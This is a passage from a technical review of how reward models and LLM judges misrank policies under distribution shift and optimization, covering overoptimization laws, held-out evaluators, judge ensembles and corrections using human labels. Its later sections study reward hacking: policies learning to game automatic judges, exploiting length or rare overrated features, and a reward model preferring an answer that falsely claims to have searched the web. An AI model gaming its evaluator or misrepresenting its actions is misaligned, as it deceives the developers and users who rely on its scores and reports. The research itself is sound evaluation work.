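C also treats any two differently worded answers as different answers. A policy that expresses the same content in different words may therefore have an extremely large C, even if the rewording barely changes raters' judgments or the reward model's scores.

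The formula supports including answers from the new policy in the reference data, which Tang and colleagues allow to be a mixture from several policies. If a tenth of the labelled answers come from the new policy, no answer can be more than ten times as likely under that policy as in the mixture, so C is at most 10, however much the new policy differs from the others. The developer then has to measure the RMSE on the whole mixture, including the new answers. This is a good argument for collecting fresh comparisons before each round of tuning, as Meta does.

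### Errors on the best answers count most

A policy usually changes because someone is trying to improve it, so it moves toward good answers. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how this shift affects a reward model's errors. The paper represents a prompt and answer together as a list of random numbers from a normal distribution. The true reward depends on a single weighted sum of those numbers, which is why this is called a "single-index model". A small neural network first learns the weights and then the curve that turns the sum into a reward.

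The improved policy has the form

π(x) ∝ e^(r(x)/β) π_ref(x),

where x is the prompt and answer and β is a temperature. This is also the best possible policy in RLHF with a KL penalty. The lower β is, the more the policy concentrates on high rewards. Measuring the reward model's error on such a policy is then a prediction problem on the reference data in which each example has the weight e^(r/β). At β = 0.2, an answer worth 1 counts 148 times as much as an answer worth 0.

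Suppose, for example, that 99 percent of the reference answers are worth 0 and the other 1 percent are excellent, worth 1. The reward model scores the ordinary answers correctly but gives the excellent ones only 0.5. Its RMSE on the reference data is only 0.05. At β = 0.2, excellent answers make up 60 percent of the improved policy's output. The policy's true value is 0.60, but its score is 0.30, so it would rank below a policy whose answers were all worth 0.4 and scored correctly. C is about 36 here, so the bound is 6 × 0.05 = 0.30, almost exactly the actual error. The worst case can arise naturally when a reward model is trained on too few excellent answers to score them correctly.

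Higuchi and colleagues prove bounds on the loss in true reward when a policy is built from the learned reward instead of the true one. The bounds depend on the error under the exponential weights, multiplied by a coverage factor and by 1/β, so a small average error on the reference data is not enough to keep the loss small. Errors that are the same everywhere have no effect. If an imperfect reward model also supplies the weights, the bounds get even worse, because training may concentrate on a narrow region that this model overrates. The theorems concern policies built from the learned reward, but the weighting argument applies equally to a policy that improved in some other way.

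The exact rates probably don't carry over to language models, because text isn't normally distributed and the rates are upper limits. The advice to test an evaluator on excellent answers doesn't depend on the exact rates, and it fits Wen and colleagues' finding that, for PPO, the most informative test pairs contained one of the best answers.

### Translated and scrambled summaries

An early experiment suggested that unfamiliar answers do more harm than unfamiliar prompts. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model from the OpenAssistant project on pairs of summaries that people had compared, with the text to summarize as the prompt. They translated the prompts, the summaries or both from English into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

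| Prompt | Summaries | Accuracy | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Confidence here is the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the preferred summary. When a well-calibrated model is 80 percent confident, it is right 80 percent of the time.

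The team then varied the size of the shift by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing words. As the summaries became more garbled, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, so the reward model was overconfident. With very garbled summaries, confidence also dropped sharply and matched the low accuracy. Mild shifts are therefore more likely than extreme ones to mislead anyone who relies on the model's confidence. Translation had about the same effect as changing 15 percent of the words.

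Accuracy fell less than expected even when the prompts were completely random. Apparently this reward model scored summaries largely on how they read and made little use of the text they summarized. That made it robust to strange prompts, but it would also fail to mark down a fluent summary of the wrong text. The experiment used one small model and one task, and translation may itself have damaged some summaries, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

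### The shelf life of a judge

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested directly how fine-tuned judges age. They divided nine language models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17 to 26 percent of a set of Olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42 to 50 percent. They built pairs from each group's solutions, matching a correct solution with an incorrect one by the same model. They then trained judges on about 70,000 pairs from one group or the other, using three base models and three training methods.

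A judge got credit for a pair only if it picked the correct solution in both orders, so random guessing would score 25 percent. These are the results on new questions for the method that combined supervised fine-tuning (imitating good judgments) with DPO:

| Base model | Trained on older answers, tested on older | Trained on older, tested on newer | Trained on newer, tested on newer | Trained on newer, tested on older |
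|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% | 57.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 58.8% |
| Mistral-24B | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% | 68.5% |

All nine judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The three base models, before any training as judges, also did worse on the newer answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. The average drop was 3.6 points for the trained judges and 3.5 for the base models. The drop alone is therefore weak evidence for Singh and colleagues' conclusion that judges aren't future-proof. Most of it may be because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot.

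The gain from retraining is better evidence, because it comes from comparing two judges on the same test. Training on newer answers instead of older ones raised accuracy on newer answers by 4.1 points on average, and by up to 7.6. It lowered accuracy on older answers by only about 1 point, so a developer who retrains the judge from scratch on recent answers gives up little accuracy on older ones.

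Updating an old judge with a shorter round of training on newer answers worked less well than training one from scratch. Singh and colleagues recommend the update as a compromise, though their raw scores give it only weak support. With DPO, the update improved accuracy on newer answers by 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points for the three base models, compared with 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 points for training from scratch.

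Unfamiliar questions often affected accuracy more than unfamiliar answers did. The team found that the best judge was 81.3 percent accurate on training questions with new answers, but only 71.1 percent accurate on new questions, probably because it had partly memorized the solutions to the training questions. A developer who tests a judge on prompts from its training set will therefore overestimate its accuracy, even if all the answers are new.

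The effects of newer answers were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that depend more on knowledge. There the judges lost at most 1.8 points, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points. The study doesn't test the ranking of policies. Both solutions in a pair came from the same model, so we can't tell from the results whether an old judge favors older policies over newer ones.

### Evaluators that held up better

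Not every evaluator gets worse when the answers change. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on scores from a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Over 100 training steps, the researchers checked 25,600 of the policy's answers against an answer key that the judge did not have. The judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers. Because this bias varied by only about 0.02, the judge would have correctly ordered any two checkpoints whose true accuracy differed by more than that, apart from chance errors. The result is impressive because the policy was training on the judge's scores, but the run was short and the questions had definite answers.

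Evaluators may also handle unfamiliar data better if they reason before scoring. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) studies critics, models that predict during training how well an unfinished answer will turn out. It compares critics that write out their reasoning first with critics that return a number directly. The reasoning critic had a modestly lower squared error on familiar data, and its advantage grew as the data became less familiar, to more than 50 percent on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Critics have a different job from evaluators of finished answers, but the result is consistent with CHARM, where judges that reasoned first were less prone to overrating SimPO.

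### Warning signs that need no labels

One way to check, without asking people, whether a new policy's answers are unlike those a reward model learned from is to score them with several reward models and see whether the scores agree. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed why this could work. They pretrained five copies of the same language model that differed only in their random seed, and fine-tuned each five times on the same preference data. On summaries like those in the training data, the 25 reward models were about equally accurate. At the largest model size, their accuracy averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8.

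When reward models from two different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time, though some disagreement is normal when the answers are similar. A reward model also gave another model's top-scoring answer a much lower score if the two didn't share pretraining. Reward models built on one base model will therefore agree too often, and a developer should prefer an ensemble with different base models. Since the free constant and the scale differ between reward models, comparing their rankings of the policies is safer than comparing their raw scores.

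Disagreement reveals only the errors that the members don't share. Suppose three reward models overrate a new policy by 0.09, 0.10 and 0.11. They agree almost perfectly, and they are all wrong by about 0.10. If their errors were −0.10, 0 and +0.10 instead, they would disagree strongly but their average would be exactly right. Eisenstein and colleagues give a real example of the first kind, a long-winded reply that didn't address the user's request and that every member scored highly. Different pretraining didn't remove such shared errors, since all the members had learned from the same preference data. Most of JuStRank's evaluators overrated Athene-70B although they came from many different developers. Disagreement is thus a good reason to distrust a ranking, but agreement is only weak evidence that the ranking is right. (Averaging several reward models as a defense during training runs into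 the same limit.)

Another approach is to measure how far the new answers are from the training data. Many developers don't publish their training data, so LeVine and colleagues used a measure that needs only the two scores for a pair of answers, the energy score:

S = −log(e^(r̂(x, y₀)) + e^(r̂(x, y₁))).

A pair of answers has high energy when both get low scores. Energy is used to detect unfamiliar text, on the assumption that reward models give such text low scores. A translated pair of summaries had higher energy than an English pair 73 percent of the time, or 77 percent if the prompt was also translated, compared with 50 percent by chance. Energy is therefore too unreliable for flagging single pairs, but averaging it over a thousand prompts would easily reveal the shift.

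A high average S may not mean that the answers are unfamiliar. S depends partly on the free constant, since adding 5 to every reward score for a prompt lowers S by 5. Low reward scores also raise S, and they can mean that the answers are familiar but bad. The most serious problem arises when the reward model gives undeservedly high scores to a new policy's strange answers. The energy score then makes these answers look familiar, even though they are the ones that would put the wrong policy first.

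Even a perfect measure of distance from the training data would flag some inputs that the reward model still scores accurately. Translating the prompts was a large change, but it lowered the accuracy of LeVine's reward model by only 2 points. Distance and disagreement are most useful for deciding which answers to show to people first.

Neither agreement among reward models nor an energy score can detect a change in what raters want. If a company's customers used to like long explanations and now want short ones, the prompts and the policies' answers may stay the same. Every reward model then returns the same scores as before, with the same agreement and energy, and only new human judgments can show that the ranking is out of date.

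## Policies trained or selected on the evaluator's own scores

The fifth premise is that nobody trained or selected the policies to raise this evaluator's score. Developers break this premise when they train a policy by other means but keep the checkpoint that the evaluator scores highest, when they use the evaluator as the training reward, or when they train on a different reward model that makes many of the same mistakes. Each practice favors answers that the evaluator overrates, so its score for the resulting policy is likely to be too high relative to that of a policy developed independently.

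### Why half of a gain can be false

Suppose an evaluator gives an answer the score r̂ = r + e, where the true reward r and the evaluator's error e are independent and each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This would be a fairly good evaluator, since it has no bias toward the original policy and orders 75 percent of answer pairs correctly.

A developer now uses it for best-of-16 sampling. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the winning answers score 2.50 on average. An answer can score this high because it is good or because its error is large, and in this model the two contribute equally. The average true reward of the winning answers is therefore only 1.25. An evaluator that had no bias toward the original policy overrates the best-of-16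 policy by 1.25. (The coverage bound would have allowed up to 2.7.)

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule for normally distributed rewards and errors:

true gain = score gain × Var(r) / (Var(r) + Var(e)).

The fraction is one half here because the variances are equal. It would be 0.23 for a reward model that orders 66 percent of pairs correctly, if all its disagreements with people were errors of this kind.

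This can easily put the wrong policy first. Suppose another team builds a policy without ever using this evaluator, and its true reward is 2.00. The evaluator's errors on its answers average zero, so it also scores 2.00. The best-of-16 policy scores 2.50 and ranks higher, although its true reward is 0.75 lower. Scoring more prompts doesn't help, because the 1.25 by which its score is too high is a policy bias. Two best-of-16 policies that both used this evaluator would be easier to compare, since both scores would be too high by a similar amount.

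### Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint

The same arithmetic applies to whole policies. Suppose a training run produces ten checkpoints, and their true values and the errors in their average scores each have a standard deviation of 0.01. The top scorer's score will be about 0.022 above the average checkpoint's, but its true value will be only about 0.011 above. It is still the best choice, because no other checkpoint has a higher expected value.

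The problem arises when the developer compares the winner with a policy that didn't go through the same selection. If a rival policy is truly 0.015 better than the average checkpoint, it is also 0.004 better than the winner, but the winner scores 0.007 higher on average.

Scoring the winner again on new prompts removes the error that came from chance, but not the evaluator's bias toward that checkpoint. Choosing among ten finished checkpoints is still the mildest violation of the premise, because it can only exploit existing differences in the evaluator's errors on those ten. Training on the evaluator's scores can produce policies on which those errors are much larger.

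### How a rare error can undo the gain

In the normal model, true reward never falls as the number of samples grows. Best-of-1,000 would have a score of 4.58 and a true reward of 2.29, both higher than for best-of-16. This result depends on very large errors being extremely rare, which is an optimistic assumption for a neural network.

Suppose instead that one answer in 1,000 has a feature that earns it a score of 10, although its true reward is −1. All other answers follow the normal model.

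| Answers sampled per prompt | Average score of the winner | True reward of the winner | True reward without the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.6 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1.51 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 0.21 | 2.29 |
| 5,000 | 10.0 | −0.98 | 2.60 |

With 16 samples the feature hardly matters, because fewer than 2 percent of prompts get an answer that has it. With 5,000 samples such an answer almost always appears, and it always gets the highest score. As the number of samples increases down the table, the score keeps rising, while the true reward rises and then falls below its starting point. A test on 500 random pairs would contain about one such answer, so the evaluator's pairwise accuracy would look unchanged.

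Heavy-tailed errors, which are extreme far more often than normally distributed ones, can do similar damage even if they are unrelated to quality. The highest scores then come almost entirely from large errors, and the true reward of the top scorers falls back toward the average. Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because once a policy has received a high reward for an exploitable feature, training makes that feature more common, even if it first appeared in only one answer in 1,000.

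Length is a plausible example of how such a feature arises. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, even at lengths outside that data. Gao and colleagues report seeing optimized policies write very long answers where people would prefer short ones.

### Measuring overoptimization

Measuring how true reward changes during optimization requires a great many human judgments. Gao and colleagues avoided collecting them by using a reward model in place of people. They treated the scores of this gold reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project, as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They set aside 10 percent of the pairs for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters,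 on the rest.

They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked both scores. As optimization went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas describe the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α reflects how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β reflects how strongly overoptimization lowers it. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Larger proxies had a lower β, so the gold score peaked higher and at a larger d.

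The best-of-n formula was tested unusually well. The team chose it using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and it still fit. The reinforcement learning formula is more of a convenient fit to the data, since its slope is infinite at d = 0.

To see what this does to a ranking, take α = 1 and β = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration, and five checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run:

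| Distance d | KL divergence | Gain in true reward | Rank by proxy score | True rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.35 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 | 1 | 5 |

The proxy puts the worst checkpoint first and gets six of the ten pairs wrong, which gives a Kendall's tau of −0.2. If the run had stopped at d = 3, the proxy would have ranked every checkpoint correctly. So an evaluator that ranks a run's early checkpoints well may still misrank the later ones.

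Limiting the KL divergence doesn't make policies from different methods comparable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same KL value can mean mild optimization with one method and severe overoptimization with another. Penalizing KL during training worked much like early stopping. It didn't raise the gold score reached at a given KL, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

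Collecting new preference data partway through should help more. Under the formula, splitting the distance d into k equal rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds βd log k to the final gain. In the example above, one run to d = 4 gains 1.23, while four rounds of distance 1 gain 4.00. This assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances add up. The team tested neither assumption, so the size of the benefit is doubtful.

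### The truth was also a reward model

One of the paper's sample questions is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 answers, with a gold score of 0.48. It picked an answer about a tornado from 100, with a gold score of −0.34. It picked an answer about a pothole from 30,000, which the gold reward model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

The experiment measures how far a policy trained on one reward model can drift from what another scores highly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out a second source of overoptimization, the difference between the labels and what people want. They also suspect that the results may not carry over to human preferences because reward models resemble each other. If the proxies shared some of the gold model's errors, real quality could have peaked before the gold score did.

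### How many comparisons a reward model needs

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data improved the gold score, but found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

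√min(log M, K).

The theory treats true rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Changing the policy by K can then raise true reward by at most σ√(2K), even with perfect knowledge of the rewards. Separately, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and nothing is known about the rest. The best of 2M normal draws is only about σ√(2 log 2M) above average, so the gain can't exceed that either. (The full version multiplies M by the share of answers relevant to a given prompt.)

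Whichever limit is lower applies. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization can't be expected to raise the true reward, although the score may keep rising. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore allows only about 0.7 more KL. If all the compared answers were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the data limit by less than 40 percent.

The first limit can also be used as a rough check without knowing the errors. Best-of-16 has a KL of about 1.84, so its true gain can't exceed √(2 × 1.84) = 1.92 standard deviations, and the gain of 2.50 in the opening example must be partly false. To use this check, a developer would have to know how the scores relate to the scale of the true reward.

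Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score for any n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. But log M explained 99.0 percent, too small a difference to show which of the two fits better. For the larger proxies, √log M fit significantly better than log M, at least when the labels had no noise.

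The role of M is also uncertain because every prompt in the training data came with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The improvement could come as much from the wider range of prompts as from the number of comparisons. The team also hasn't tested the formula with human preferences or with actual policy training. Still, it seems safe to conclude that extra data has sharply diminishing returns, and that a KL limit suitable for a large dataset may be far too loose for a small one.

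### Overoptimization without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, avoid the problem, since they never build a separate reward model. They used each method to train summarization models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters under seven different limits on KL, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones.

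Quality again rose and then fell as KL increased. When the KL limit was loose, policies often peaked after a quarter of the training data. The formula for reinforcement learning also fit these results well, but a simple quadratic in d fit about as well. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, and the largest model hardly deteriorated at all when trained with IPO. GPT-4's verdicts are an imperfect measure of quality, but the policies weren't trained on them, so the decline is hard to dismiss as an artifact.

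DPO implicitly defines a reward, based on how much more likely the policy is to write an answer than the model it started from. Rafailov and colleagues measured how accurately this reward predicted held-out preferences. They found that this accuracy had almost no relationship with policy quality for DPO and SLiC, and only a weak one for IPO, which came entirely from differences in model size. A developer therefore can't rank DPO checkpoints by this accuracy.

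These results matter for evaluation even if the evaluator wasn't used in training. A reward model trained on the same preference pairs as the policy is likely to have learned the same accidental patterns, and will give the policy higher scores for them. This may be why reward models overrated SimPO, another policy of this kind.

### Scoring with a held-out evaluator

The obvious precaution is to score the policy with an evaluator that took no part in its training. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their preference data in half and trained separate reward models on each half, in seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They then trained policies against reward models from the first half and scored them with reward models from the second.

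The two scores agreed closely at first. Later they diverged, with the held-out score always lower, as we would expect if the policies were exploiting errors specific to the reward models they were trained on. Larger reward models were more robust. But Bai and colleagues call the experiment inconclusive, because the reward models from the two halves might fail in the same ways.

The normal model shows how much this matters. Give the held-out evaluator an error of the same size as before, with a correlation of ρ between its error and the training evaluator's. After best-of-16 on the training evaluator, the held-out evaluator will show a gain of 2.50 × (1 + ρ)/2:

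| Correlation between errors | Gain on the training evaluator | Gain on the held-out evaluator | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.50 | 2.37 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 |

A held-out evaluator measures the gain correctly if its errors are independent of those of the evaluator used to train or select the policy. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, half of the false gain carries over to the held-out score. At 0.9, the two evaluators nearly agree, but almost half of the gain they agree on is false. The gap between their scores reflects only the part of the overestimate that they don't share. The same problem occurs when a developer trains on one reward model and ranks policies with another that has similar errors, whether or not the second is considered held out.

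Reward models can share errors for several reasons. In Anthropic's experiment, both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers judging the same kinds of answers. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models built on the same base model also tend to overrate the same answers. Using a different base model and different data doesn't help if both groups of raters were impressed by the same things. If people usually prefer a confident answer and rarely check the facts, any reward model that predicts their choices well will reward confidence. Bai and colleagues give an example with two answers. One is an admission of not knowing how something works, with a suggestion to search the web. The other is falsely presented as the result of such a search and gets some details wrong. Their reward models scored the second much higher.

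A more recent design, in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), uses evaluators that differ more. Every 20 training steps, it scores the policy on unfamiliar tasks with both the judge that supplies the training reward and a stronger judge from another model family. It treats a growing gap between their scores as the sign of trouble. A constant bias in either judge shifts all of that judge's scores equally, so it can't produce or hide a growing gap. Because both judges grade answers against a list of criteria, counting the criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects also shows where the overestimate comes from. However, *Rubric Dropout* doesn't treat the stronger judge's scores as the truth, and a bias that grows equally in both judges wouldn't show up in the gap.

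A held-out evaluator also gradually stops being held out as developers use it to choose between policies. A developer who stops training when the evaluator's score peaks, or who tries 30 configurations and keeps the highest-scoring one, is selecting on the evaluator's errors. This inflates the score less than training on the evaluator does, but the selected policy's score is still too high, and an unbiased estimate requires another evaluator or new human ratings.

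### Averaging several evaluators

If evaluators make different mistakes, their average should be harder to exploit than any one of them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much harder. For J judges whose errors have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the error in their mean is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

The first term shrinks as judges are added, but the second approaches ρσ². Dividing σ² by the whole expression gives the number of independent judges the group is equivalent to. In an audit with real models, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than 1.8.

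The true figure could be somewhat better. Afrin and Shihab had to measure errors against another judge, and they show that random noise in a reference judge looks exactly like an error shared by the whole group. But if the reference judge makes the same mistakes as the group, the measured errors will be too small.

With these numbers, replacing one judge with four in the best-of-16 example lowers the score gain from 2.50 to 2.28 and raises the true gain from 1.25 to 1.37. The overestimate shrinks by more than a quarter, but the chosen answers get only slightly better. The audits found the same pattern. In the best-controlled audit, where judges chose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems, using five judges instead of one clearly reduced the overestimate, by 0.11 on the common scale. It also raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval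 from 0.3 to 5.8. Only about 3 percent of the policy's answers were correct, so the result may not apply to stronger policies.

More elaborate ways of combining the judges' scores didn't do detectably better than a plain average. These included taking the lowest score, subtracting a penalty for disagreement, and weighting judges by how their errors were correlated. With only 120 test prompts, the comparison could have missed small advantages.

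No method that uses only the judges' scores can find the errors they all share. If an answer's true quality were higher by any amount h and every judge's error on it were lower by h, all the scores would stay the same. A developer who sees only the scores can't tell the two cases apart, so they need outside information about quality, and may need a lot of it. Afrin and Shihab derive a guarantee on how far the chosen answer's score can be off, assuming the errors are bounded, but with 80 labelled prompts it was too loose to rule anything out. They estimate that a useful version would need about 100,000 pairs of answers.

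### A reward that stayed close to the truth

Training a policy on an evaluator's scores doesn't always make them unreliable. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, for example, the judge's scores stayed about 0.05 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps. The policy improved from 72.2 to 76.8 percent on a standard mathematics test, close to the 76.9 percent it reached when trained with the answer key.

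Before training, the researchers adjusted the judge's probabilities with two parameters, which they fitted on 1,024 labelled answers from other language models and then kept fixed. This calibration may not explain the good result. The researchers also tested a second judge that used the same 27-billion-parameter language model and the same calibration procedure, but a more ordinary way of reading off the probability. Its scores were further from the truth, 0.09 to 0.13 too low, yet they didn't become increasingly inflated during training either. The setting may not have given the policy much opportunity to exploit either judge.

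That setting was narrow, with one policy trained once, only on mathematics, and a judge more than ten times its size. The researchers work for the company that built the judge. In a separate run on problems that the policy usually failed, the judge overestimated accuracy, giving an average score of 0.28 when the true accuracy was 0.17. Its bias was therefore +0.11 on the hard problems, compared with about −0.05 on the full set. A developer who trained two policies on different problems and compared the scores from their training logs could easily rank them in the wrong order.

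### When policies game their evaluators

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) describe in *Which Loopholes Get Found* how automatic judges have sometimes given high scores to answers with no content. Whether a policy learns to exploit such a weakness depends on the judge, the task and the policy's starting point. Lyu et al. trained policies that they had deliberately made more prone to gaming. These policies learned to game the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 runs on easy problems. Honest attempts at a hard problem rarely earn a reward, so an undeserved reward has a greater effect on training. Policies without this alteration didn't start gaming within 300 steps.

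More accurate judges were not always harder to game. One judge was 97.9 percent accurate on ordinary answers, but policies gamed it in all three of its runs on hard problems. The model it was built from was 93.3 percent accurate, and policies gamed it in only one of three runs. Accuracy on the answers that policies usually write does not show how a judge will score the few unusual answers that gaming depends on.

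It is less clear whether more capable policies exploit reward models more. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters overoptimized by about the same amount, whereas NVIDIA reported that its larger and more capable policies exploited reward models more often. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, both tiny by current standards, and warned that stronger models might behave differently, so NVIDIA's experience is probably the better guide to today's policies.

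Testing an evaluator before training can't establish whether it will still be reliable at the end. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRS*, argue that developers should check it on the policy's current answers and revise it when it fails. They point out that a fixed evaluator can be gamed, but can also become less able to tell answers apart, because the policy's answers received increasingly similar scores as it improved. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, go further and update parts of the reward model at every training step, using the policy's internal activations.

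Such updates may provide a better training reward, but they mean the training log can't be used to rank checkpoints, because each score comes from a different evaluator. To compare the checkpoints, the developer has to score them all again with a single version of the evaluator, preferably one that none of them was trained on.

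## Correcting reward-model scores with human labels

A developer can estimate an evaluator's bias toward a policy by having people judge a few hundred of that policy's answers. Suppose the evaluator scores 10,000 answers from policy A at 0.70 on average, although A's true value is 0.62. People then rate a random 400 of these answers, and their ratings average 0.08 lower than the evaluator's scores for the same 400. Subtracting 0.08 from 0.70 gives 0.62.

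The developer doesn't need to know why the evaluator overrates A, because the evaluator's average error on the 400 labelled answers is the same as on the other 9,600, apart from chance. This only works if the labelled answers come from A and are chosen at random. A correction measured on another policy's answers, or on answers that users complained about, can be badly wrong.

The correction also has sampling error. If the evaluator's errors on single answers have a standard deviation of 0.3, their average over 400 answers has a standard error of 0.015. The standard error of the gap between two separately corrected policies is about 0.021. The developer could instead average the human ratings alone, so the evaluator is only worth using if it gives a more precise estimate than that average for the same number of labels.

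### Correcting a win rate

In the earlier example of an inverted ranking, policy A truly won 55 percent of comparisons with B, but the evaluator reported 45.6 percent. Write p for A's true share of wins and p′ for the reported share. Let a₁ be the evaluator's accuracy when A truly wins and b₁ its accuracy when B does (q_A and q_B in that example). In this notation, the earlier formula for the reported share is

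p′ = p·a₁ + (1 − p)(1 − b₁).

Solving for p gives the error-rate correction:

p = (p′ + b₁ − 1) / (a₁ + b₁ − 1).

With p′ = 0.456, a₁ = 0.60 and b₁ = 0.72, the formula gives 0.176 / 0.32 = 0.55, which is the true share. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

The developer estimates a₁ and b₁ from comparisons that people have also judged. Reusing rates measured on an older policy can give a wrong result, because the formula is very sensitive to them. If a₁ was 0.64 for the older policy, the corrected share is 0.176 / 0.36 = 0.49, and B ranks first again. Using the evaluator's overall accuracy of 0.654 for both rates gives 0.36, which is much further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. More comparisons don't remove this error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and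 colleagues, 2026) proves for a closely related estimator that wrong error rates leave a bias however much data the developer collects.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, works with numerical scores as well as with wins and losses. Its basic form is the calculation that opened this section:

estimate = (average of r̂ on N unlabelled answers) + (average of r − r̂ on n labelled answers).

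The estimate's expected value is E[r̂] + E[r] − E[r̂] = E[r], so it is unbiased even if the evaluator is very inaccurate. Its variance is Var(r̂)/N + Var(r − r̂)/n. Scores are easy to collect, so the developer can make N large and the first term small. But if the evaluator is inaccurate, or scores on a different scale from the human ratings, r − r̂ can vary more than r does. The estimate is then less precise than the plain average of the human ratings.

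A weight λ on the scores solves this problem:

estimate = (average of r on labelled answers) − λ × (average of r̂ on labelled answers − average of r̂ on all answers).

The second bracket is positive if the labelled answers happened to score higher than usual. In that case the human average is probably too high as well, and the formula lowers it. If there are so many scores that their overall average is practically exact, the variance per label is

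Var(r) − 2λ·Cov(r, r̂) + λ²·Var(r̂).

Var(r − λr̂) is smallest at λ = Cov(r, r̂)/Var(r̂), where it equals Var(r) − Cov(r, r̂)²/Var(r̂). This simplifies to (1 − ρ²)·Var(r), where ρ is the correlation between scores and human ratings on single answers. Combining human labels with scores can therefore give the same precision as using up to 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many labels alone.

| Correlation ρ | Value of one label | Labels saved |
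|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 1.56 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 2.78 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 81% |

These gains are upper limits because they assume an unlimited supply of unlabelled answers. With only ten unlabelled answers for each labelled one, a correlation of 0.8 multiplies the effective number of labels by 2.39 instead of 2.78.

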